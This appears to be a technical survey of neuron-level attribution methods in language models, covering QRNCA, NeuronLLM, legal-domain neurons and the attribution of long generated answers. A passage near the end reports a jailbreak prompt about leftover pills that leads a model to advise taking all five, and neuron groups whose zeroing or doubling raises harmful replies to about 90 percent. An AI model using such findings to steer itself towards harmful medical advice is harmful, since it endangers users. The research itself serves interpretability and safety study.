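| QRNCA with common neurons left in | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

QRNCA has the highest ratio in every column, and tests on Mistral-7B gave similar results. But a ratio hides the size of the changes. Random neurons score 2.0 in one column because they changed the probability by 0.08 percent on their own questions and 0.04 percent on the others. The changes behind the larger ratios are as follows, with the change on the neurons' own questions first and the change on unrelated questions second:

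| Method | Subjects, doubling | Subjects, zeroing | Languages, doubling | Languages, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted knowledge neurons | +932% / +922% | −86% / −85% | +1,081% / +162% | −87% / −48% |
| QRNCA without the discount | +2,404% / +983% | −83% / −74% | +1,225% / +190% | −82% / −37% |
| QRNCA | +77% / +18% | −28% / −5% | +249% / +7% | −56% / +2% |

(The exact averages for doubling in the language set, 248.64 and 6.91, give a ratio of 36.0, not the published 41.2.)

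On school subjects, doubling QRNCA's neurons had less than a tenth of the effect of doubling the adapted knowledge neurons, and zeroing them had about a third of the effect. The ratio rose because the effect on unrelated questions fell even more. So most of what a plain gradient score finds in this format seems to matter for any question with lettered options. The filters remove much of it, and the remaining neurons have a more specific but weaker effect.

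The very large percentage increases are also easy to misread because they depend on the starting probability. A probability of 0.5 can rise by at most 100 percent, while one that goes from 0.01 to 0.10 rises by 900 percent, and that option may still not be the most probable. An average increase of 2,404 percent is only possible if the correct letter started with a probability below 0.04 on at least one question. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. If zeroing some neurons raised the probability by 50 percent on one unrelated question and lowered it by 50 percent on another, the average change would be zero.

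The test also measures specificity to a field rather than to a single query. The unrelated questions came from other subjects or other languages, so a neuron that affects every Arabic question equally would pass. Such neurons could explain why the ratios for languages are much higher. The researchers translated the prompt templates as well as the questions, so the entire Arabic prompt differs from the French one, and a neuron that helps the model read Arabic would affect only the Arabic questions. If the discount used all 600 queries, this neuron would also stay under the 30 percent limit, because each language makes up only a sixth of the set. A better test of relevance to one query would use other questions in the same language about the same relation.

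### Flipping and predicting answers

The researchers also counted how often an intervention changed the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

| Method | Subjects, doubling | Subjects, zeroing | Languages, doubling | Languages, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Adapted knowledge neurons | 1.4% | 3.8% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| QRNCA | 12.6% | 18.2% | 16.6% | 24.8% |

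They describe this as knowledge editing, but the result is weaker than the edits in BERT, which installed a chosen new answer in a third of cases. A flip here can be from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a flip to a wrong answer can produce any of the three wrong options.

The table shows that the intervention that lowered the correct letter's probability more changed fewer answers. Zeroing the adapted knowledge neurons lowered that probability by 86 percent on school subjects but changed only 3.8 percent of answers. Zeroing QRNCA's neurons lowered it by 28 percent and changed 18.2 percent. Probably the first intervention lowered the probabilities of all four letters together, so the same letter usually stayed ahead. Judged by changed answers, the filters made the selected neurons more effective as well as more specific.

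In a second application, the researchers tried to predict the correct option from the neurons alone. They pooled the selected neurons for a subject, computed the gradient of each option letter's probability with respect to these neurons, and picked the letter with the largest total. On new questions, this method was 96 percent accurate in biology, 67 percent in chemistry and 89 percent in geography, compared with 96, 71 and 89 percent for the model's own answers.

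This close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The gradient of a softmax probability contains the probability itself:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial a_i} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_i} - \sum_v p_v\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial a_i}\Big).$$

An option to which the model assigns a very low probability therefore gets a gradient close to zero for almost any neuron. A comparison with random neurons would show how much of the accuracy comes from this effect, but the researchers compared the method only with random guessing and the full model. Each subject also had only about 20 questions, so the gap in chemistry is one question. The researchers had also replaced the wrong options with options from other subjects, so a model could often find the right one just by recognizing which option was about chemistry.

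Finding the neurons for one query took an average of 120 seconds on three V100 GPUs. At that rate, the 1,152 queries would take about 38 hours. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) used QRNCA as the gradient-based comparison on models that process both images and text, and reported that its own gradient-free method was substantially more efficient.

### How long were the answers?

The options in these tests were mostly short. The geography question asking for the term for migration decreasing with distance has the answer "distance decay", a biology question has "produce ATP", and a physics question has a length in centimeters. Some options are longer, such as a seven-word phrase in a computer science question, but none of the published examples is an explanation or a paragraph. The school questions and their options both came from MMLU, so nobody had to convert free-form answers into this format.

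The language questions use triplet facts again. They come from a multilingual version of LAMA and cover five relations: place of birth, employer, musical instrument, location of headquarters and host country. In the English example, the question is where Sergey Lavrov was born, and the options are Montevideo, Bengaluru, Parsons and Moscow. The model can choose Moscow just by matching a Russian name to a Russian city, even if it has stored nothing about Lavrov's birth.

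*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that this problem is widespread. Models can often answer multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question, and the rankings of several models change when they have to write their own answers. If a model finds the correct option by a shortcut, even a perfectly accurate attribution score will identify the neurons used for the shortcut.

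Unlike the older method, QRNCA works on left-to-right models with gated blocks and can handle questions whose answers are longer than one token. But its target function is still the probability of one token, and the researchers measured only the answer letters after each intervention. They never had the model write a long answer with the selected neurons doubled or set to zero. It is therefore still an assumption that the neurons QRNCA finds, which help a model choose an answer, also help it write one.

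### Recognizing an answer and writing one

This assumption may not hold. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer, so the model has to compare it with the alternatives and find its label. To write the answer itself, the model has to retrieve the content and put it into words, but it doesn't need to find a label.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found evidence that models first choose an option and then find its letter in a separate step. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions with four options. They trained linear classifiers to read the correct option from the residual stream, then reassigned the letters at random without moving the options. In the middle layers, right after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the position of the correct option but not its new letter. In the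 late layers, just before the answer, the reverse was true.

Wong and colleagues then took the part of the residual stream that the classifiers used and copied it from one prompt to another. Copying it right after the options had almost no effect on the answer, but copying it at the last token before the letter had a strong effect. Attribution scores at that last token would therefore tend to favor neurons that handle the letter. The model selects the content earlier in the prompt, and connects it to a letter partly through attention. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) mentions earlier work on "correct letter heads", which attend to the option letters and promote the right one. QRNCA doesn't score attention heads.

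The same results also partly support the multiple-choice format. If the first step is a judgment about content, then neurons that recognize the right answer influence the letter, and a gradient that covers the earlier positions could find them. But Wong and colleagues point out that models may use different strategies when they have to give an explanation or write out the answer.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that neurons can look important for a question but have nothing to do with its content. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capitals and selected 12 neurons for each question by their effect at the last token of the prompt. Setting them to zero reduced the gap between the logits of the two letters by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But when he gave the selected neurons their activations from a different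 capital question, the gap barely changed, even when the answer to that question was the other letter. The activations were nearly the same for all the questions. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten, and still did after he swapped the options.

QRNCA would have removed that neuron because it would have appeared in every cluster. The experiment supports the filter and shows that comparing against random neurons is not enough. Replacing the activations with those from a similar question better tests whether the neurons carry anything specific to the query.

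In a second experiment, the answers were words instead of letters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had on a simpler question, which asked for the main character. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". This kind of change reversed the model's preference for 28 of 32 questions in three small models, and the same neurons had much less effect on other questions. The two experiments also used different models, interventions and ways of selecting neurons, so the letters may not be the only reason for the contrast. But the contrast is what one would expect if answering with a letter relies heavily on neurons that are the same for every question.

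### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, give two reasons for using the multiple-choice format. It requires only one prediction, which takes less compute than calculating gradients for every token of a long answer. It also provides wrong answers for comparison. A method that uses only the correct answer can't distinguish a neuron that supports that answer from one that supports all the candidates.

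QRNCA does not make use of the second advantage. Its target function is the probability of the correct letter among all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.10, each of the three wrong letters has 0.05, and other tokens share the remaining 0.75. A neuron that doubles the probability of every letter raises the target from 0.10 to 0.20, although the model is no closer to the right answer. Li and colleagues call their own method NeuronLLM, and it uses the probability of the correct letter $c$ among the four letters only:

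$$F = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}.$$

In the example, this is $0.10/0.25 = 0.40$ before and $0.20/0.50 = 0.40$ after, so the neuron gets no credit.

NeuronLLM looks for neurons that matter for a whole task, such as judging the sentiment of a review. It takes five example questions, writes each in three versions with the options shuffled, and adds up the integrated gradients over the versions. For each question it keeps the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores as candidates for helpful neurons and the 5,000 with the lowest as candidates for harmful ones. It discards any neuron that is helpful for one question and harmful for another. If $\text{IG}_i(p)$ is the score of neuron $i$ on prompt $p$, $p_{jt}$ is version $t$ of question $j$, and $K_j$ is the set of candidates for that question, the final score for the remaining neurons is

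$$\text{ACE}_i = \sum_{j\,:\,i \in K_j}\ \sum_{t=1}^{3} \text{IG}_i(p_{jt}).$$

The 100 highest and 100 lowest neurons are the result. QRNCA marks down neurons that recur across queries, while NeuronLLM favors them.

To lower a model's accuracy, the researchers set helpful neurons to zero and doubled harmful ones, and to raise it they did the reverse. They changed 100 neurons in total and tested four tasks: classifying names, splitting sentences into phrases, sentiment and commonsense questions. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the tasks:

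| Model | Lowering, NeuronLLM | Lowering, QRNCA | Raising, NeuronLLM | Raising, QRNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 33.0% | 4.0% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54.2% | 18.7% | 22.8% | Accuracy fell |

For Llama-2-7B, these percentages mean that average accuracy either fell from about 54 to 26 percent, close to guessing among four options, or rose to about 63 percent.

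The comparison is not entirely even. Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best one, which they couldn't do for QRNCA because it finds only helpful neurons. They also gave QRNCA their own way of adding up scores over a task, so the results are weak evidence of how it performs on single queries with its own filters. But NeuronLLM still did better when it used only helpful neurons, with a reduction of 42.1 percent in Llama-2-7B against 30.3 percent for QRNCA. This suggests that its advantage comes partly from the target function, not just from adding harmful neurons.

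In a further test on 300 questions about names, doubling the activations of the neurons from QRNCA raised the probability of the correct letter by 139 percent, but also raised the probabilities of the wrong letters by an average of 106 percent. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probabilities of all four letters in 272 of the 300 questions. Doubling the activations of NeuronLLM's helpful neurons raised the probability of the correct letter by 155 percent and lowered those of the wrong letters by 23 percent. Setting these activations to zero lowered the probabilities of all four letters in 81 questions.

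Comparing the four letters excludes neurons that promote letters in general, but not neurons that connect the chosen option to its letter. These neurons make the correct letter more likely than the others, whatever the task or the order of the options. Li and colleagues found that many neurons appeared in the results for more than one task, and that changing 100 of these shared neurons lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by an average of 38.5 percent. They interpret the shared neurons as representing abilities that several tasks have in common. Since all four tasks used the same format, the shared ability might just be answering multiple-choice questions.

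### Legal reasoning

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, used only multiple-choice questions for law, from China, the United States and Switzerland. They decided against long answers because a legal argument can have many valid wordings, researchers have not agreed on how to grade such answers, and language models are sometimes worse graders than people. For comparison, they added medical questions, PIQA (questions about everyday physics), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a translation task.

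They scored neurons by gradient times activation, where the target function is the probability of the target output $y$ given the prompt $x$. For the legal questions, $y$ is the correct option, so the score again relates to choosing an option rather than writing an argument. The models generated longer texts in mathematics and translation, but the method description does not specify how the target function handles a $y$ of many tokens.

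The researchers averaged the scores over a training set for each task and set the top 0.5 percent of neurons to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this meant 5,570 neurons, a number that fits if they counted both factors of each gated unit and also the coordinates of the queries, keys and values in attention. Across seven models, this usually reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Some of the results, in percent, show how varied the comparisons were:

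| Model | Task | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese law | 64.5 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swiss law | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PIQA | 83.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | US law | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIQA | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

Each PIQA question has two options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of physics but still picked an option would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.0 more likely means that the model had stopped giving valid answers. Some unchanged models also scored far below chance and did better after the researchers disabled random neurons, which suggests that these scores partly measure whether the model follows the answer format.

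Testing each task's neurons on the other tasks is more informative. In the two Qwen3 models, zeroing the neurons for one task made accuracy collapse on nearly all the others. Onami and colleagues then removed from the lists any neurons that appeared for all seven tasks. The number of these shared neurons ranged from zero in GPT-OSS-20B to 2,055 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After that, zeroing a task's remaining neurons mainly harmed that task in every model. As in QRNCA, the researchers could identify the specific neurons only after removing the common ones.

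The lists for the three legal tasks overlapped more than most, and in three models, zeroing the neurons for one legal task tended to lower accuracy on the other two. Onami and colleagues suggest that some neurons serve legal reasoning across jurisdictions. But in four models, the legal lists also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and PIQA. They attribute this to neurons that are important for reasoning in general, but it could also be due to the answer format, since law, medicine and PIQA had multiple-choice answers while mathematics and translation did not. Comparing the neurons found for the same legal questions with and without options could help separate the two explanations.

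## Attributing a long generated answer

A multiple-choice question has an obvious number to differentiate, the probability of the correct letter, but an answer that the model writes itself has no such number. Suppose a model is asked why ice floats and answers, "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." To compute gradients for this answer, a researcher runs the model again on the question followed by the answer. This run gives the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it. The researcher can combine these probabilities, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, into a target function in several ways, which can rank the neurons differently.

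### The probability of the whole answer

The most literal target is the product of all the probabilities, $P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines its scores this way. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of $P$ and takes a neuron's highest score over all token positions. But a product of many probabilities soon becomes very small. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.8,

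$$P = 0.8^{50} \approx 0.000014,$$

and the gradient shrinks with it:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial a_i} = P \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial a_i}.$$

For one answer and a one-pass method, this doesn't change the ranking, because the same tiny factor multiplies every neuron's score. It becomes a problem when a researcher averages scores over several answers. A 10-token answer with the same probability per token has $P = 0.107$, so it would count about 7,500 times as much as the 50-token answer.

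The product also defeats the purpose of integrated gradients, which is to use gradients from the whole path. At a point on the path where each token's probability is 0.7 instead of 0.8, $P$ is only about a thousandth of its final value, so the gradients there contribute little. Nearly the whole integral then comes from the end of the path, close to the actual activations.

### The sum of log-probabilities

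Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$L = \log P = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j.$$

For the 50-token answer, $L$ is −11.2, and its gradient no longer contains the factor $P$. Li and colleagues describe this sum as a common target for answers of several tokens, although they used one-letter options themselves. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) applies it to neurons. For each token of a brand name, the method adds the name's earlier tokens to the prompt and computes integrated gradients for that token's log-probability. It then adds up the scores. It counts a neuron's activation only at the position just before each token.

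The sum has a bias of its own, which comes from the softmax. Let $z_t$ be the logit of the token in the answer, and let $\bar{g}_i$ be the average gradient of all the other tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial a_i} = (1 - p_t)\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_i} - \bar{g}_i\Big).$$

The factor $1 - p_t$ is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. A one-pass method therefore weights the same effect on the logits fifty times as heavily at the uncertain token. In an explanation, the uncertain tokens may be those where several words would fit, such as "because" or "since", while a model that has learned the reason may give "dense" a probability near 1 after "less". Using the log-odds of each token, $\log\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$, would remove this factor.

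Another option is to average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average likelihood over a stretch of generated tokens. In the example, this average stays at 0.8 no matter how long the answer is. But the "neurons" in that study are coordinates of the feed-forward block's output. DistilGPT2, for example, has 4,608 of them, 768 in each of its 6 layers.

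### A contrast between two answers

The difference between two answers can also serve as the target. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares a correct answer $y$ with an incorrect one $y'$ for the same prompt $x$:

$$m = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{n} - \frac{\log P(y' \mid x)}{n'},$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of tokens in the two answers.

Dividing the summed log-probability by the answer's length keeps a longer answer from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a summed log-probability of −2.2, and twenty have −4.5, but the average is −0.22 in both cases.

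The researchers used this formula only to test circuits they had already found from the first token of each answer. For the expression "2 * 5", that token is just the "2". They rescored the circuits on complete answers for four tasks in Qwen3-8B. On two of the tasks, the pattern was broadly similar to that for first tokens, although one arithmetic circuit became less faithful. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses the first token when an answer has several.

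The difference in log-probability between two long answers may depend mostly on one word. "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" and "Ice floats because it is more dense than water" share their first five words, whose log-probabilities cancel. At the next word, the log-probabilities of "less" and "more" differ by exactly the difference between their logits, which earlier studies used as the target for verbs. The remaining words add little if they are about equally likely in both versions.

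When several answers are correct, *Beyond Patching* adds up their probabilities. This works for a short list of possible endings but not for an explanation. An explanation with two possible wordings at each of 20 places has over a million versions. A researcher can include only a few of them, for example by sampling several answers from the model.

### What a single total leaves out

The following made-up scores show how three neurons affect the log-probabilities in a 50-token explanation:

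| | 20 grammatical tokens | "less" | "dense" | "water" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | +0.02 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Neuron B | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |

Neuron A ranks first, although it only makes words such as "the" and "is" slightly more likely. Neuron C has a strong effect on two important words but gets a total of zero.

Researchers can avoid some of this cancellation. If neuron C acts just before "dense" and again just before "water", it has a separate activation at each position, and one backward pass gives a score for each. These scores cancel only if the researcher adds them. But if a single activation at the word "ice" in the question affects both later words, the two effects cancel inside the gradient, and separating them requires a backward pass for each word. Taking the maximum over positions, as in the study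 of cultural understanding, does not separate them either, and it also discards positions where a neuron makes the answer less likely.

Scoring each token separately keeps all this information. *ProToken* (2026) does this with gradients of each output token's logit, to trace generated text back to the participants who jointly trained a model. The paper notes that neurons for medical knowledge may be highly active even while the model is writing "the". But a 200-token answer then has 200 rankings, and someone has to decide which tokens matter. One could score only the tokens that carry the content. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *TokenShapley* that users often want evidence for particular numbers, years or names rather than a whole sentence.

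Even separate scores leave out effects that pass through the model's choice of words. If the model would have written "Ice floats because it contains air" without a certain neuron, every later sentence might also have been different. The gradient treats the written words as fixed, so it measures how the neuron affects the probability of the thirtieth token when the first 29 stay the same. Finding out what the model would have written requires changing the neuron and letting the model generate a new answer.

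### The cost of length

For a 200-token answer from Llama-2-7B, with 16 steps and one layer moving at a time, the number of backward passes depends on the method and the target:

| Method | Target | Calculation | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Each token separately | 200 × 32 × 16 | 102,400 |
| Integrated gradients | Sum over the answer | 32 × 16 | 512 |
| One-pass method, such as RelP | Each token separately | 200 × 1 | 200 |
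| One-pass method, such as RelP | Sum over the answer | 1 | 1 |

QRNCA took about 120 seconds for a query with three prompts. If it also moved one layer at a time, it made 1,536 passes in those 120 seconds. At that rate, 102,400 passes would take more than two hours. Longer texts would increase that time because each pass would process more tokens.

Li and colleagues give the computation these gradients require as a reason to use answer letters. That is a good reason if each token needs its own scores. But with a summed target, integrated gradients need 512 passes for the whole answer, the same number as for one letter in one prompt, though each pass takes longer.

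Batching can reduce the compute needed for separate scores. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) handles $B$ target tokens in each backward pass, so $n$ tokens need $n/B$ passes instead of $n$. With $B = 20$, a 200-token answer needs ten passes instead of 200, although each pass does more work.

### ADAG and distant effects

ADAG, the system that groups neurons by their role in a set of prompts, measures that role in two ways. For a neuron with activation $a$, input token embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and candidate next-token logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$, they are

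$$\text{input attribution}_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \text{output contribution}_k = a\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a},$$

with gradients from RelP.

Arora and colleagues used output contributions to test how far a neuron's influence reaches. They took 100 web documents, cut each to 128 tokens, and computed every neuron's contribution to the logit of the actual next token at each position. They then found the position of the neuron with the largest contribution in each layer. In the first layer, this neuron was at a position before the one making the prediction in more than half of cases. Later layers acted more locally. A method that reads neurons only at the position just before each answer token, like the one for brand names, would therefore miss many of the most influential early-layer neurons.

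The test covers running text, so it shows that researchers can compute scores for every token of a passage, but each score still applies to one next-token prediction. ADAG's attribution graphs, which show how input tokens, neurons and candidate outputs influence one another, also cover one prediction each, because each graph starts from the five highest logits at a single position.

For the questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues used ADAG to sort the neurons into 64 groups, then set each group to zero. The model normally answered the Dallas question with "Austin" (96.5 percent probability). Most groups made little difference when removed. Removing the one labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas" (93.4 percent), and removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. On a question about Georgia, the model seems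 to have given "Georgia" a higher probability than "Atlanta" even with no groups removed, and removing a group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the more likely of the two.

A second experiment came closer to long answers. It used a jailbreak prompt, a message that leads a model to give a harmful reply. In the prompt, an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and doesn't know which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five. An earlier study had produced more than 150 variants of the prompt, with harmful reply rates ranging from 0 to 88.5 percent.

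Arora and colleagues built a graph for each variant from the last token before the reply and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then set groups to zero or doubled them at every token position and had the model write 50 replies to the original prompt. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it was coherent:

| Group changed, with ADAG's label | Neurons | Harmful, zeroed | Harmful, doubled | Incoherent, zeroed | Incoherent, doubled |
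|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |

The first two groups had large effects in the expected direction. One responds to "pills" and steers the model towards safe advice, while the other responds to "ridiculous" and makes harmful advice more likely. Their attribution scores correlated with the rate of harmful replies across the variants, at −0.70 and 0.71. This shows that a small set of neurons selected from a single next-token prediction can change the content of a whole reply.

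The last two labels are misleading. Zeroing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and zeroing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. With 50 replies, the standard error is 6 or 7 percentage points, so an increase from 28 to 38 percent could easily be chance. Zeroing the first group also made a fifth of the replies incoherent, which suggests some general damage. The table has no random groups of the same size to help measure this damage.

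The graphs explain only how the reply begins. That may work well here because the opening words often determine whether the model gives advice or declines. In an explanation of why ice floats, the decisive word could come ten or fifty tokens later, and a graph from the first token might not include the neurons behind it.

### Neurons for hallucination and for using a text

Other recent work on neurons and generated answers looks for a general tendency rather than the cause of one answer. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons whose activity predicts hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The researchers found these neurons using simple questions, but the neurons also predicted hallucinations in specialised fields and in answers about things that don't exist. The researchers also changed the neurons' activations to see which other tasks this affected. But a neuron can predict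 an error without causing it, for instance by responding to an unfamiliar name, and its activity does not show which false claim the model will make. A later study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), re-examines whether such neurons exist.

Other studies look for neurons that help a model use text in its prompt instead of relying on its training. *IRCAN* (2024) strengthened 1 to 16 such neurons and found that models followed the text substantially more. On multiple-choice questions that required drawing conclusions from the text, the method had trouble finding the right neurons, and strengthening the ones it found made the model rely more on its training. This is another sign that neurons found in one answer format may not serve the same purpose in another.

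*SCoNE* (2026) continues this approach with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It multiplies the weights of five neurons by 7 and tests the models on seven question sets, with five retrieved documents per question. One set, ASQA, was designed for long answers. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to relevant documents and, separately, for neurons that respond to irrelevant ones, then trains those neurons further. Both papers look for neurons that are meant to help with many questions, so their results do not explain why a model wrote a particular sentence.

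The study of brand names is more specific to the content. For 100 pairs of competing brands, the researchers changed the neurons for both brands while Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek model generated text, and counted how often each brand appeared. Counting works well here because a brand name is easy to recognise in any sentence, unlike an explanation of density.

### Tracing long answers to the input

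Research has made more progress in tracing long answers to the input text than to neurons. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines the task as scoring how much each source, such as a sentence of the prompt or the model's own earlier reasoning, influences a generated sequence. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces selected prompt tokens with a neutral marker, measures the change in the summed log-probability of any chosen part of the response, and divides this change among the tokens. The contributions can be positive or negative and add up to the total change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses the summed log-probability, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens.

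Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that score the prompt separately for each generated token and add the results. These methods leave out the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. Suppose 90 percent of the influence on one generated token comes from prompt sentence A and 10 percent from sentence B. The next token gets 10 percent of its influence directly from A, 30 percent from B and 60 percent from the previous token. Counting only direct influence, B matters three times as much as A. But A's total share is

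$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64,$$

while B's is 0.36. With all the direct shares in a matrix $A$, the totals are $A(I - A)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. On tasks that take several steps, this correction improved attribution by 40 percent on average, across several methods and measures.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) reports that older tools become very slow on long outputs and tend to attribute the output to the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input. Its method, FlashTrace, traced influence back through the reasoning and was over 130 times faster. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses integrated gradients to measure how much each reasoning token affects the final answer, and finds that only a small fraction of the reasoning contributes meaningfully.

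Attention heads provide another way to find sources, because a head's weights directly show which positions it reads. *RCStat* (2025) uses selected heads to match a generated passage with parts of the prompt. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) found that a single head was enough to locate the source of answers copied from a document. They also found, across three models, that about ten heads accounted for most of the effect when the answer was copied, but more than 30 were needed when it came from memory. The feed-forward blocks were consistently more important for answers from memory.

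This is a reason to include neurons in the attribution. Attention heads work well for tracing copied text, but when a model explains why ice floats without a document to copy from, much of the relevant computation may happen in the feed-forward blocks.

### What does not carry over to neurons

The summed target and the faster calculations need little change to work with neurons, but other parts of these methods are harder to adapt. A prompt has a few dozen sentences, whereas Llama-2-7B has 352,256 neurons. Each neuron has one activation per token, so a question and answer of 250 tokens produces about 88 million activations. Neighbouring neurons also need not have anything in common, unlike neighbouring words, which form sentences that a person can read and score as a unit.

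Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero because positive and negative influences would otherwise cancel as they pass from token to token. Doing the same for neurons would remove those that work against the answer, which can be part of the mechanism.

The larger difference is that attributions to neurons are harder to check than attributions to sentences in a document. Researchers often know which sentence contains the answer, and they can delete it without affecting the model's ability to write. They don't have a list of the correct neurons, and removing a neuron can damage unrelated parts of the answer.

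### Testing neurons on freely written answers

The simplest check would be to ablate the selected neurons and measure how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. But the model might now write that ice "has a lower density than water", which is equally correct. The original wording would be less likely, although the explanation had survived. A better test lets the model write new answers and scores the claims in them:

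1. Choose questions with many acceptable answers and list the claims that a correct answer needs.
2. Sample several correct answers from the unchanged model, score the neurons on each, and keep those that score high on most of them.
3. Set these neurons to their average activations, or double them, throughout the generation of new answers.
4. Have people or a language model judge which claims appear, which false claims the answer makes, and whether it is coherent, without knowing which neurons the researcher changed.
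5. Repeat the test with random neurons from the same layers with similar activations, and with unrelated questions.

Suppose the model's answers normally contain 90 percent of the necessary claims, compared with 88 percent after a change to random neurons and 40 percent after a change to the selected ones. Changing the selected neurons then lowers the score by 48 points more than changing random ones. If this difference is only 3 points on unrelated questions, the effect is specific. If it is 45 points, the neurons are probably necessary for writing any explanation. Testing a related question, such as why oil floats on water, would help show whether the neurons concern ice in particular or density in general.

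Such a test needs about 340 answers per condition, not 50, to detect a rise from 28 to 38 percent with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues) points out that judgments of free text are costly and give only coarse feedback on an intervention. The judge can also affect the result. The pill prompt led to harmful advice in 5.5 percent of replies in the original study but 28 percent in the ADAG experiment, which used a different judge and different instructions.

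In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) used whole responses to select attention heads rather than neurons. They started from pairs of long responses that differ in one respect, such as verse and prose. They measured how much each head contributed to the difference, then steered the model by changing the heads that contributed most. They tested refusal, sycophancy and style in three models. These are properties of a whole response, so the method does not have to separate the claims within it.

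No study of neurons seems to have combined scores from a complete long answer, claim-by-claim judging of new answers, and both random neurons and unrelated questions as controls. The ADAG experiment with pills is the closest, but its scores came from one position and its judge looked for harmful advice rather than assessing individual claims.
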